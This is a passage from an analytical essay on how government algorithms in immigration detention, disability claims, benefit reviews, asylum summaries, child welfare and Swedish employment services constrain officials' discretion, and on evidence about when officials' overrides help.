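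The share of people released fell from roughly 30–40 per cent in 2013–2014 to 1 or 2 per cent in 2018–2019, a drop of more than 90 per cent, according to an analysis of ICE data done for the plaintiffs and cited in Midpage's case summary, *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) mentions a study that estimated that removing the release option from the software cut releases by half. If both estimates are sound and cover comparable groups, removing the option accounts for only part of the fall in New York.

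The complaint also alleges that the New York office adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody at about the same time, which could be another cause. An officer whose managers want everyone detained will probably detain people whatever the software recommends. The two changes came too close together for a simple before-and-after comparison to separate their effects.

The court issued a preliminary injunction in 2020, holding that the law requires ICE officials to make "an individualized custody determination" (quoted by lawyers in a later detention case published by Habeas Dockets). That December, the detainees' lawyers returned to court with a motion, published by NYCLU (2020), which stated that ICE's witness could not name any substantive policy the agency had changed in response to the injunction. ICE was also still using the 2017 version of the software, which, according to the motion,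 never recommended release and classed significantly more people as risks.

In 2025 the lawyers reported that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) puts the detention rate at 99.8 per cent, which implies about 500 cases. These figures come from one side, and they do not show which version of the software officers had by then. They suggest that ordering officials to decide each case individually is not enough to make them do it.

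### A fixed path through a disability claim

Software can also restrict how an official reasons while leaving every outcome open. Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, gives the example of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which the US Social Security Administration requires its disability examiners to use for initial decisions. Whereas the Risk Classification Assessment produces a risk score, eCAT takes the examiner through the five steps that the regulations prescribe, with questions and fields to complete at each step. It uses her answers to generate the agency's official explanation of the decision, which administrative law judges and federal courts may later review.

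Talbert is concerned about arguments that don't fit any field in the software. If the law lets an examiner weigh a claimant's evidence in a way that matches none of the fields, she may leave that reasoning out, and the official explanation will still look complete. A judge cannot tell whether she considered the argument and rejected it or had nowhere to enter it. The claimant can't challenge the omission either, because nothing in the record suggests it.

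Talbert's main example is a software update that stopped examiners from inadvertently using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a result. Such rules link a claimant's age, education, experience and capacity for work to a finding on disability. The agency changed the software's settings without amending the regulation. This is a weaker example than the loss of the release option, as he partly acknowledges. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was blocking a common mistake, in which case examiners lost no lawful option. But if the regulation did allow some of them to use the rule this way, the agency took away a lawful option in every office at once.

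US agencies must usually publish a binding rule in draft and invite comments before adopting it. Talbert would apply that duty to software if officials must use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, if it limits lawful lines of reasoning across cases, and if its output becomes part of the record that courts review. Talbert argues that eCAT does more than organise examiners' case-by-case decisions, as an agency might claim, because examiners cannot adjust the constraint for an individual claimant. The English rule against fettering raises a similar problem, because an examiner can hardly act on something new if the form has no space for it. A free-text field would remove much of the problem if its contents appeared in the official explanation.

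### Choosing which claims to review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine learning model that helps pick Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, and a "Targeted Case Review" checks whether a claimant is getting the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's defence that the model only helps select cases and a member of staff always decides what happens to the claim. The department also says reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, and its permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

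The defence is reasonable for payments, because a reviewer who has the claimant's evidence can conclude that nothing is wrong. But starting a review has its own effects, because the claimant has to find documents, answer questions and perhaps worry for weeks about losing the money. The department starts the review before the reviewer sees the case, so she can end it but cannot prevent it. She also cannot overrule the model on claims it did not select, because she never sees them.

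The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, found that 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. The figure seems to describe reviews in general, not those that the new model selected, so it is a benchmark for the model rather than evidence against it. A model that doubled the figure would spare many people a review that finds no error. Whether 21 per cent is low also depends on how many errors a random selection of claims would turn up.

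The Lab also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Careful reviewers cannot correct this kind of problem. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each include 2,000 people with a payment error. The model sends 1,000 people from one group for review and 500 from the other, and a fifth of those selected from each group have an error. If the reviewers judge every case correctly, they find 200 errors in the first group and 100 in the second, but they also review 800 people without errors in the first group and 400 in the second. Anyone who later reads the department's records without adjusting for selection will think that the first group has twice as many errors.

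The effects of a ranking also depend on how much there is to distribute. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model an agency that sorts people into ranked categories and serves each category in turn until it runs out of places. Everyone above the cut-off gets a place, and everyone below it gets nothing. If the agency runs out partway through a category of *n* people, after serving *m* people in higher categories with a budget of *B* places, each person in that category has a chance of:

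(*B* − *m*) / *n*

In a hypothetical group of 200 homeless people, half are from group X and half from group Y. The top category has 45 people from X and 5 from Y, the middle one has 50 from each, and the bottom one has 5 from X and 45 from Y. The table shows the share of each group that gets housing as the budget shrinks.

| Places | Group X housed | Group Y housed | Gap in points | X's chance relative to Y's |
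|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 150 | 95% | 55% | 40 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 70% | 30% | 40 | 2.3 times |
| 50 | 45% | 5% | 40 | 9 times |

As the number of places falls from 150 to 50, the gap in percentage points stays the same, but the ratio rises from 1.7 to 9. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking the ratio can grow without limit as places become scarce. They contrast this with giving each category a fixed share of the budget, where halving the budget halves everyone's chance and leaves the ratio unchanged, provided no category had more places than people before the cut.

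Moon and Guha assume that nobody in the example treats X and Y differently within a category, which isolates the effect of the ranking. The ratio would be the same even if the housing officer were entirely fair. It may even be justified if people in group X need housing more urgently, but the mathematics cannot show whether they do. The same arithmetic applies when the agency imposes something people don't want. If the DWP ranked claims strictly and then lost half its reviewers, the remaining reviews would fall more heavily on whichever group was most common at the top of the list.

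### Summaries of asylum interviews

*Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, lists summaries of asylum interviews among the uses of AI that the Home Office is trialling or has adopted. An asylum caseworker must decide whether to believe a person's account and whether it shows that they would be in danger if they went home. The interview is often the main evidence for both, so a tool that summarises it can affect the decision even if it doesn't recommend an outcome.

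The Allegheny workers could check a risk score against the family's records because the score was added to the file. A summary replaces part of the file, so a caseworker who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with. She also can't override it as she could a score. She can edit a sentence that she knows is wrong, but if the software has left out a threat the applicant mentioned, nothing in the summary will show her that it is missing.

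Small changes of wording can strongly affect whether a caseworker believes an applicant. For example, an applicant might write in his statement that the police came in February, then say in the interview that they came "towards the end of winter, maybe March". The transcript shows that he is unsure of the date. If the summary gives the date as March, the caseworker sees a contradiction and may count it against him. She could then repeat the summary's mistake in a refusal letter as one of her reasons.

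Errors in summaries are also harder to count than errors in scores. An agency can check scores against what later happened to thousands of people, but to check a summary, someone has to read it alongside the full transcript and look for omissions as well as false statements. Summaries with few false statements could still be unreliable if the software often left out the passage on which the decision depended.

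The official could do the same check in every case, but the summary saves time mainly because she does not read the whole transcript, so she saves less time if she checks more carefully. Links from each sentence of the summary to the matching passage would help her catch false statements quickly, though not omissions. Caseworkers who read long transcripts under time pressure also miss things and write poor notes, so it is fairer to compare the summary with one they would write themselves than with a perfect reading.

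Sometimes an official knows that a record is wrong but cannot correct it. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border control software with Helios, which holds watchlist records rather than advisory scores. A dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the old system in real time, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. Under Helios only the owner of the original data could correct them, and staff had no proper way to report an error to that owner. The Home Office told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the faulty record.

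In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office later set up a temporary reporting system. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. A manager who counted complaints before the system existed would have badly underestimated how many records were wrong. Austria's AMAS, which protected advisers' corrections, was better in this respect.

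### Caseload, targets and blame

A duty to explain rejections costs little if the official has plenty of time. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes *a* minutes and rejecting one takes *d* minutes more. An official with *n* recommendations and *T* minutes can reject at most:

(*T* − *na*) / *d*

If an official has two hours to review 40 recommendations, and takes 2 minutes to accept one and 8 to reject one, she can reject at most six, or 15 per cent, however many are wrong. If her manager gives her 50 recommendations for the same two hours, she can reject three, and at 60 she can't reject any. She could work late or leave some cases undone, but both have drawbacks. So an agency can truthfully say that it has no target for rejections even though its target for completed cases limits them.

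Officials may also have less time than the agency thinks. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) observed one child welfare agency for two years. Caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into several algorithms, whose faults disrupted the agency's procedures and led to inconsistent decisions. The caseworkers had to work around these problems on top of their usual duties. Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", an existing term for the effort of keeping broken systems going.

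Repair work limits discretion because it takes up the hours a caseworker would need to question an output. When a tool often goes wrong, she has more outputs to question and less time to do it. Saxena and Guha describe harm to the decision process, which can occur even when a family gets the right decision. Their evidence comes from one agency, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. But software logs probably wouldn't show the problem at all, since they record that a caseworker accepted a score but not that she spent the morning re-entering the data behind it.

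Saxena and Guha also describe a simple tool that worked better. It helped caseworkers make decisions within a "trauma-informed" framework, which takes account of what a child has been through. They credit the tool with better outcomes for families, though an ethnography without a comparison group is limited evidence for that. The agency also had to invest heavily in the conditions for using the tool properly, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tool itself.

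Fear of blame, in addition to the time involved, discourages caseworkers from rejecting a score. Saxena and Guha point out that child welfare agencies face public anger both when they remove children from their parents and when a child they left at home comes to harm. A caseworker who acts on a high score can point to it if things go badly, but if she closes the case despite the score, a later inquiry would use her written reason for rejecting it against her. In the Fribourg experiment, a forecast seemed to affect caseworkers in a similar way, although they did not have to explain their decisions.

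This pressure mostly makes officials more cautious, as it may have done in Allegheny County. Immigration officers probably feel it too, because someone they detain needlessly attracts less attention than someone who commits a crime after release. Requiring a supervisor's approval can make this worse by adding work, but it can also help because the supervisor then shares the blame.

### The argument for structure

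Agencies do have good reasons to restrict officials' discretion. The Dutch grants officers who gave a girl less money because she could sew had a great deal of practicable discretion. A fixed sequence of questions would have made it harder for them to decide on that basis, and a duty to write down their reasons would have exposed it. The five steps in eCAT come from a regulation, so software that makes examiners follow them also makes them follow the law. When the agency finds that examiners keep making the same mistake, it can change the software to prevent it nationwide in an afternoon, whereas retraining would take months and might not work.

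According to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, the Risk Classification Assessment was originally meant to train officers and strongly discourage them from detaining people who posed little danger and were unlikely to abscond. But ICE data obtained for the paper showed blanket detention of low-risk people in the New York area. The paper accuses officers of manipulating the tool.

This history exposes a gap in the argument for structure, though it doesn't refute it. Required steps and fixed options restrain the officials who use the software but not the people who configure it. An arbitrary setting also harms more people than an arbitrary officer does, because it applies to every caseload. The argument is therefore much stronger when an agency has to announce and justify changes to the options, as Talbert proposes for significant changes, than when a manager can make them unnoticed.

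An official who must give reasons for an unusual decision can still make it if she can defend it, but software that lacks the option may prevent her from making it at all. If officials must give reasons only when they reject the tool's recommendation, the requirement catches only some bad decisions. An official who distrusts foreigners, for example, won't have to explain herself when she accepts a recommendation to act against one.

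### What makes disagreement practicable

The most important design choice is to show every lawful outcome on the screen, with a field for reasons that the designers did not anticipate. If an agency's software has no option to release someone, giving its officers more time or better training won't help much. This choice is also one of the easiest to implement, since it requires a few more buttons and a text box.

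Giving staff more time to review recommendations takes more money. An agency should set caseloads that leave staff enough time to reject recommendations properly, as often as they would if rejecting took no longer than accepting. It can estimate how often that is by giving some staff lighter caseloads for a few weeks. If their rejection rate rises from 5 per cent to 15 per cent, the normal caseload was probably keeping them from rejecting more.

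Asking caseworkers for reasons helps the agency find faulty rules. If thirty caseworkers write that a person recommended for removal has already left the country, someone should fix the data. Asking for a reason for every accepted recommendation would mostly produce boilerplate. It might be better to ask for a sentence on every rejection and on a random sample of acceptances, with the same deadline for changing either. Supervisors should not use the number of rejections to judge staff.

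Where a model selects the cases, reviewers need a way to reach those it did not select. The DWP could send them a small random sample of unselected claims and let them refer others that worry them. It could also let them close a review before anyone writes to the claimant if the reason for selection is plainly mistaken. This would restore some choice over whom to investigate, but it would also burden the people whose claims were reviewed at random.

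Caseworkers should read the transcript before the summary so that they can notice what the summary leaves out, even though starting with the summary saves more time. They can then use the summary to find passages in the transcript again. The Home Office would lose much of the time saved if it required this order for every asylum claim, but it could require it before any refusal, when an omission is most likely to put someone in danger.

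## Are decisions better when officials depart from the tool?

Giving officials the time and authority to reject a tool's advice costs money, and is hard to justify if rejecting the advice makes their decisions worse. The Allegheny hotline workers overrode miscalculated scores more often than correctly calculated ones, which is encouraging, but a correctly calculated score can also lead to a bad decision. To judge whether departures improve decisions, researchers have to track what happened to the people concerned and estimate what would have happened if the official had accepted the tool's advice.

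### When a departure can help

An official can improve on a tool if she knows something relevant that the model doesn't. A model built on a family's history cannot take into account that a violent father moved out last week. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When their decisions diverged from the score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors. That is a good reason if the family's circumstances have changed, but a caseworker could also give it to justify a decision she had already made.

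A departure can also help when the model's prediction is right. Most tools predict risk, whereas officials often have to decide who would gain most from help. Economists call this gain the treatment effect, which is the difference between how someone would do with the help and without it. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, sets out the conflict for employment programmes. Let *a* be a jobseeker's chance of finding work alone and *b* the chance after a programme. An agency that gives need a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, should fill its places in order of:

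*w*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*)

Suppose a programme would raise Maria's chance of finding work from 20 to 25 per cent and Johan's from 50 to 70 per cent. Maria needs help more, because she is more likely to stay unemployed without it, but Johan would gain more from it. If there is one place, Maria should get it when the agency gives need more than one third of the total weight and gain the rest, and Johan should get it when need has less than one third. A tool that predicts only need will always put Maria first, however accurate it is, so a caseworker who picks Johan may be serving the agency's aims better than the tool does.

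The conflict disappears only if the benefit of a programme shrinks steadily as people's own chances improve. Rambjer argues that this roughly holds for detention before trial, which prevents the most misconduct among the defendants most likely to commit it. It is much less likely to hold for job programmes. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, describe the same conflict in homelessness services, where the rules favour the most vulnerable household but evaluators count how many households stay housed.

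### Outcomes under the decision nobody took

Suppose a child protection team investigates 30 of 100 reported families. A tool would also have picked 30, but only 10 of the same ones, so the team investigated 20 families that the tool would have left alone. If no child in those 20 families comes to harm, the visits may have protected them, or there may never have been any danger. Researchers can't tell which, because they see outcomes only under the decision the team took. This difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, also affects the 20 families that the tool would have picked and the team did not investigate, since nobody knows how much a visit would have helped them.

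Leaving out the families with missing outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because the team's decisions determined which outcomes were missing. If the team investigated the families that sounded worst on the phone, the high-scoring families it didn't investigate are probably safer than other families with the same scores. A researcher who looked only at them would conclude that the tool overestimates risk.

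One solution is to give officials the tool in randomly selected cases. Another is to find an agency that assigns cases to officials more or less at random, and compare the stricter officials with the more lenient ones.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, took the first approach in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Their trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. After someone had read out the allegation, a team member looked up the family on a screen. For roughly half of the households, chosen at random, the screen showed each child's score from 1 to 20, with the household's highest score most prominent. For the others, it showed no score. A household that was reported again stayed in the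 same group.

The score summarised the family's history, most of which the workers could also look up, and left out the new allegation. The screen showed it as the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years, which was below 0.5 per cent for a score of 1 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. It did not recommend an action, and nobody had to consult it. The teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where one was available.

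Grimon and Mills measured harm from statewide hospital records, which the workers never saw. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 per cent fewer injury-related admissions, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. A difference at least this large would arise about 7 per cent of the time if the tool had no effect. An index combining six types of hospital visit, including injuries, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and all six measures fell individually. A difference in the index at least this large would arise just under 5 per cent of the time if the tool had no effect. They had registered the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, although other methods gave similar results. The share of children with the most extreme harm dropped from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent, though that comparison was not registered in advance either. The study found no clear effect on repeat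 reports or removals, and was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

The results are therefore promising but not conclusive. The centre that built the tool also helped run the trial, which is another reason for caution, though the trial's use of outside hospital records makes this less of a concern.

The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than others. The estimated gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller when teams had the score, but none of these reductions is distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have withdrawn because it came from a software error. The score also seems to have changed whom the teams investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points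 more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with it investigated the two groups at about the same rate. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20.

### How teams chose better without following the score

The teams protected more children when they had the tool, but they investigated about 30 per cent of families with or without it. They were also about as likely to investigate families with low scores as families with high ones, whether or not they had the tool. An earlier draft reported a slight change in this pattern, but the change disappeared when the researchers excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

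The tool changed which families the teams picked at any given score. When a team had the score, the children it decided not to investigate later suffered less harm. Since these children received no investigation, the difference probably reflects better selection. Investigators, who did not see the scores, also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 per cent when it did not.

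Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what was new. When the score was available, teams mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more often in their notes and used more words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit was in harder cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The workers may also have considered both how high the risk was and where a visit would help. In the previous year, teams had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the highest score, and another visit to those children might have achieved little.

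This explanation fits the data, but the researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted workers to look at the family's history. A third group of teams that got only a reminder to check the history would have helped settle the question.

The trial compares teams with and without the score, so it doesn't directly show whether the teams should have followed it more closely. It could not include a group in which the algorithm decided, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations and does not allow one on the basis of a score alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in automation's favour, that children whom only the teams would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. Even so, children did slightly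 better under the teams with the tool than they would have under automation, unless a visit had an implausibly large effect. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the claim in the abstract that the combination "would outperform" automation is too strong, but the estimates give no reason to think automation would have done better.

They also looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate. These children later suffered far more harm than average when the teams worked without the tool, but only slightly more when the teams had it. Haim and Vaithianathan's proposal to screen in high-scoring cases by default would therefore have added many investigations in this county and caught few children in danger whom the teams had missed.

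### Departures at the Swedish employment service

Sweden's public employment service used a tool that estimated whether a jobseeker would find work unaided within six months. Rambjer examined 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022. The tool gave caseworkers one of three recommendations without ever showing them the underlying score: to let the person search alone, to provide job search assistance from a private company, or to provide intensive support such as training.

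The caseworker made the final decision after a remote meeting, but a committee had to approve moving anyone into job search assistance against the tool's recommendation. The agency also strongly advised caseworkers to follow recommendations for job search assistance, and required a reason if they did not. Counting only the choice between a programme of some kind and searching alone, caseworkers departed from 13.5 per cent of recommendations on average. They rejected about 54 per cent of recommendations for a programme, but only 9 per cent of those for searching alone. Some of these apparent departures may be delays, because the agency's data did not record assignments and Rambjer had to infer them, mostly from whether the person started a programme within three months.

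The needs measure is how many of the people left to search alone found full-time work within six months. If two caseworkers each leave 90 per cent of their jobseekers to search alone, the one who is better at spotting who needs help will have more of them find work. This is hard to calculate for the algorithm because some people it would have left to search alone went to programmes instead.

Rambjer adapted a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had developed for bail decisions. It works as follows:

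1. Choose a score and keep only the jobseekers at or above it, all of whom the algorithm would have left to search alone at that cut-off.
2. For each caseworker, calculate the share of these people she left to search alone, and how many of them found work.
3. Draw a line through the caseworkers' results and extend it to a caseworker who left everyone to search alone.

For example, if 62 per cent found work under caseworkers who left 80 per cent alone, and 60 per cent under those who left 90 per cent alone, extending the line to 100 per cent gives an estimate of 58 per cent for the algorithm at this cut-off. Repeating the steps at other cut-offs gives an estimate to compare with each caseworker, strict or lenient.

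On this measure, the caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points worse than strict adherence to the tool, and only about 20 per cent of them did better than it. Compared with choosing people at random, following the tool raised the employment rate of those left to search alone by 1.8 points, while the caseworkers' choices raised it by 0.5 points.

The tool that outperformed the caseworkers was not very good. The agency put its accuracy at 68 per cent, against 57 per cent for random classification. It relied heavily on the jobseeker's postcode, and when staff checked case files by hand, they found that 20 to 25 per cent mentioned a job or course missing from the registers used to train the tool. The agency had also weakened the tool by applying different cut-offs to people who had been unemployed for longer. Without those cut-offs, its advantage over random choice would have been 2.8 points. Managers'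 choice of cut-offs therefore reduced accuracy almost as much as the caseworkers' departures from the tool did.

If caseworkers were instead pursuing the other aim, helping the people who would gain most, total employment should have risen with the number of departures, but it fell. Compared with no departures, an average rate of departure reduced full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 points. The estimate at twelve months is smaller and not distinguishable from zero, though earnings were still about 3 per cent lower. Six months is an unfavourable time to judge a programme because participants tend to put off looking for work, and the study could not reliably follow people beyond a year. But Rambjer attributes most of the six-month loss to whom caseworkers sent to programmes rather than how many people they sent.

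These conclusions depend on several assumptions. Jobseekers picked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would get, and caseworkers' leniency was almost unrelated to their jobseekers' characteristics, so the assignment looks random. Caseworkers must also have affected people's chances only through the decision, which is plausible because private companies provided the job search assistance and a separate unit monitored job searches. The weakest assumption is the one behind the extended line. Caseworkers left between 71 and 97 per cent of people to search alone, and the method assumes that their results would continue along the same line to 100 per cent. When Rambjer replaced this assumption with the best and worst possible outcomes, the range was too wide to be informative.

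By departing from the tool, the caseworkers also changed which groups got help. The table shows the share of each group that the algorithm recommended for a programme and the share that caseworkers assigned to one.

| Group | Algorithm | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Sweden | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |

Rambjer finds that the algorithm favoured immigrants by about 7 percentage points, even after adjusting for each group's estimated employment prospects. Caseworkers removed most of this imbalance by sending more natives to programmes. But natives were then less likely to find work within six months, and there was no clear effect on immigrants. Equal access to a programme is of doubtful value to people if it delays them in finding a job and doesn't benefit them later.

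The Colorado trial mainly compares officials who had a tool with officials who had none, while the Swedish study compares officials' decisions with the tool's own. The results therefore don't show that Colorado's social workers have good judgement and Sweden's caseworkers don't. The Swedish caseworkers may have done better with the tool than they would have without it. The officials also worked under different conditions. Colorado teams always had an allegation that the model had not used, knew what went into the score, and discussed each case together. A Swedish caseworker saw only the tool's category, and decided after a remote meeting with someone she might never see again.

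### Judges who override and the few who do it well

The best-known result on overrides comes from American courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

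The successful judges seem to have been more likely than the others to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. This difference would explain why more information doesn't always help, since the facts that catch an official's attention may not be the ones that predict what will happen.

Bail also suits algorithms better than social services do. A judge deciding on release is largely forecasting misconduct, whereas a caseworker also has to choose which kind of help would work. The finding is therefore weak evidence about departures that depend on who would benefit. It does suggest that officials are often poor at forecasting, including when they are confident enough to overrule a model.

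In Sweden, Rambjer found that caseworkers who were better than the algorithm at judging who needed help also had more jobseekers in work overall. This result is partly circular, because she sorted caseworkers by the employment of the people they left to search alone, who make up most of the total. The better caseworkers were neither more experienced nor better paid than the others, but they departed from the tool less often.

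### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Researchers have also asked whether officials make a tool's effects more or less equal. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises work on the Allegheny screening tool by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who concluded that workers' decisions were less racially unequal than decisions based on the tool's scores alone would have been, whether or not the workers intended this. One worker, for example, dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the family's current situation. If Black parents in the county are more likely to have such records, ignoring the old ones would reduce the racial disparity in decisions.

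Rittenhouse (2026), by contrast, found that the tool itself reduced disparities between Black and white children, both in screening and in removals from home. Cheng and her co-authors compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse compared decisions after the county adopted the tool with earlier ones. Both findings can be right if workers and the tool together treat Black and white children more equally than either would alone. The Colorado estimates point the same way but are imprecise.

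A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. If workers ignored high scores for Black children who were in danger, the gap would shrink and those children would suffer. Cheng and her co-authors looked at who was investigated, so their finding cannot rule this out. Rittenhouse also examined false positives and false negatives, and reports that adopting the tool probably improved welfare for both groups.

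### Do poor overrides justify allowing fewer of them?

An agency could read the Swedish and court studies as an argument for restricting discretion, because most officials did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. The usual reply is that officials were pursuing lawful aims that the researchers did not measure.

The Swedish records allow a partial check of that reply, because caseworkers had to give a reason for rejecting job search assistance. The table compares how often people then found work on their own with the average jobseeker's estimated rate of 55.6 per cent.

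| Caseworker's reason for letting the person search alone | Cases | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already getting help from a body that employers and unions fund | 295 | −16.5 |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

Caseworkers who let company directors search for work alone were probably applying a rule that the tool left out, since the agency's criteria count a seat on a board as a ground for ineligibility. These decisions look like mistakes on the needs measure because few of the directors found full-time work. The same applies to people who were already getting help elsewhere, so the reply is right about these cases. However, having a job lined up is also a ground for ineligibility, and those departures made caseworkers look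 better, so unmeasured rules do not account for the poor average.

Decisions about jobseekers who declined a programme are harder to judge. Caseworkers had to consider jobseekers' preferences, but they could still assign someone to a programme and refer a refusal to the unit that decides on sanctions. Accepting a refusal respects the person's wishes but may leave them without help they need. An agency could reasonably prefer either approach, and it can't choose between them using employment figures alone.

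For most departures, no such check is possible. Caseworkers sent roughly 11,000 people to programmes after the tool had recommended that they search for work alone, and did not have to say why. Rambjer's estimates suggest that these departures reduced employment at six months and that keeping people out of programmes against the tool's advice increased it, but both estimates are too imprecise to rely on. If the pattern is real, the agency should look more closely at decisions to add people to programmes than at decisions to keep them out, whereas an overall limit on overrides would restrict both.

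A limit would also change which overrides officials make. Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who can use a fixed number of overrides over a period. Suppose she has one override and two cases to come. In each case there is an even chance that departing from the tool would help, and when it does, the average gain is 10 points of welfare. Saving the override for the second case is worth 5 points on average, so she should use it in the first only for a gain of at least 5. She will therefore follow the tool in the first case even if departing would gain 4 points, and if departing would gain 20 points in both cases, one person will miss out. The limit makes her more selective, which is useful if she tends to override carelessly but wasteful if she can already tell good departures from bad ones. The model assumes that she can tell them apart, but the judges' results cast doubt on that assumption.

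Forbidding overrides would also create legal problems. In the EU, a recommendation that caseworkers always had to follow would very likely count as an automated decision under the *SCHUFA* ruling. In Colorado, always following the tool would conflict with the laws that determine which allegations an agency must investigate.

Poor average results do justify requiring officials to show what their departures achieve. Saying that departures serve other aims is a weak defence if nobody will name the aims, because most of them have effects that an agency can look for. If caseworkers send people to training for its long-term benefits, for example, those benefits should appear in later earnings. The 502 departures based on a person's good chance of finding work also suggest that asking for a reason can be better than limiting departures. In these cases, caseworkers chose people who did better than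 average, perhaps because they had to write down their reasons. They may also have had more information, since follow-up meetings are usually longer than first meetings and reveal more about how the person has been looking for work.

The Swedish agency chose to allow more discretion. In April 2023 it introduced a new model, which it says is 74.9 per cent accurate, and let caseworkers override any recommendation without a committee's approval. Caseworkers now also see the main factors behind each prediction. A more accurate model is harder to improve on, but the list of factors may help caseworkers notice what the model has missed. Rambjer's data end before the change, so they can't show which effect is larger.

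## What has to be recorded before the tool's influence can be audited?

To learn what caseworkers do when they see a recommendation, and whether they are right to reject it, an auditor needs records of how they use the tool. The accuracy figure that Sweden's employment service gives for its new model does not measure either of these things. Most agencies do not collect such records by default.

### Auditing the model and auditing its use

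In a model audit, auditors run the software on past cases, compare its predictions with what happened, look for errors that fall more heavily on one group, and check the data for gaps. In a use audit, they examine how far the output changes officials' decisions, whether officials reject wrong outputs more often than right ones, and why they follow or reject them.

An audit of a tool's model and an audit of its influence can reach different results. If auditors had tested the Allegheny County model on correct inputs, they would have found nothing wrong with it, even while hotline workers were seeing miscalculated scores. The Fribourg forecast would have failed almost any model audit, yet caseworkers rearranged their meetings around it. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that accuracy tests offer little assurance that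 predictions will improve decisions, and that agencies should evaluate a predictive tool like any other policy, by comparing what happens with and without it.

### A minimum record for each case

An agency that wants to make a use audit possible should keep at least the following for each case.

| Field | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including later edits | Whether the model had the right facts, and whether the official changed the output by changing an input |
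| Model version and cut-offs | Whether two people with the same facts got different outputs because the agency had changed the software |
| Output as displayed | What the official saw, such as a number, a colour or only a category |
| Whether the official opened it | Whether the output could have affected her decision |
| Time spent on the case | Whether she had time to read the file before deciding |
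| Her view before seeing the output | Whether she changed her mind, and in which direction |
| Final decision, and who made it | How often officials depart from the output, and which ones do |
| Reasons for agreeing or disagreeing | Whether she relied on something the model lacked |
| Later outcome | Whether departures turned out well, as far as the selective labels problem allows |

Agencies can easily overlook edits to the inputs. Swedish caseworkers could correct a jobseeker's details during the meeting and run the model again. A caseworker who disagreed with a recommendation could override it or change an input until the recommendation changed. If the agency kept only the last run, a caseworker who had changed the input would appear to have agreed with the model.

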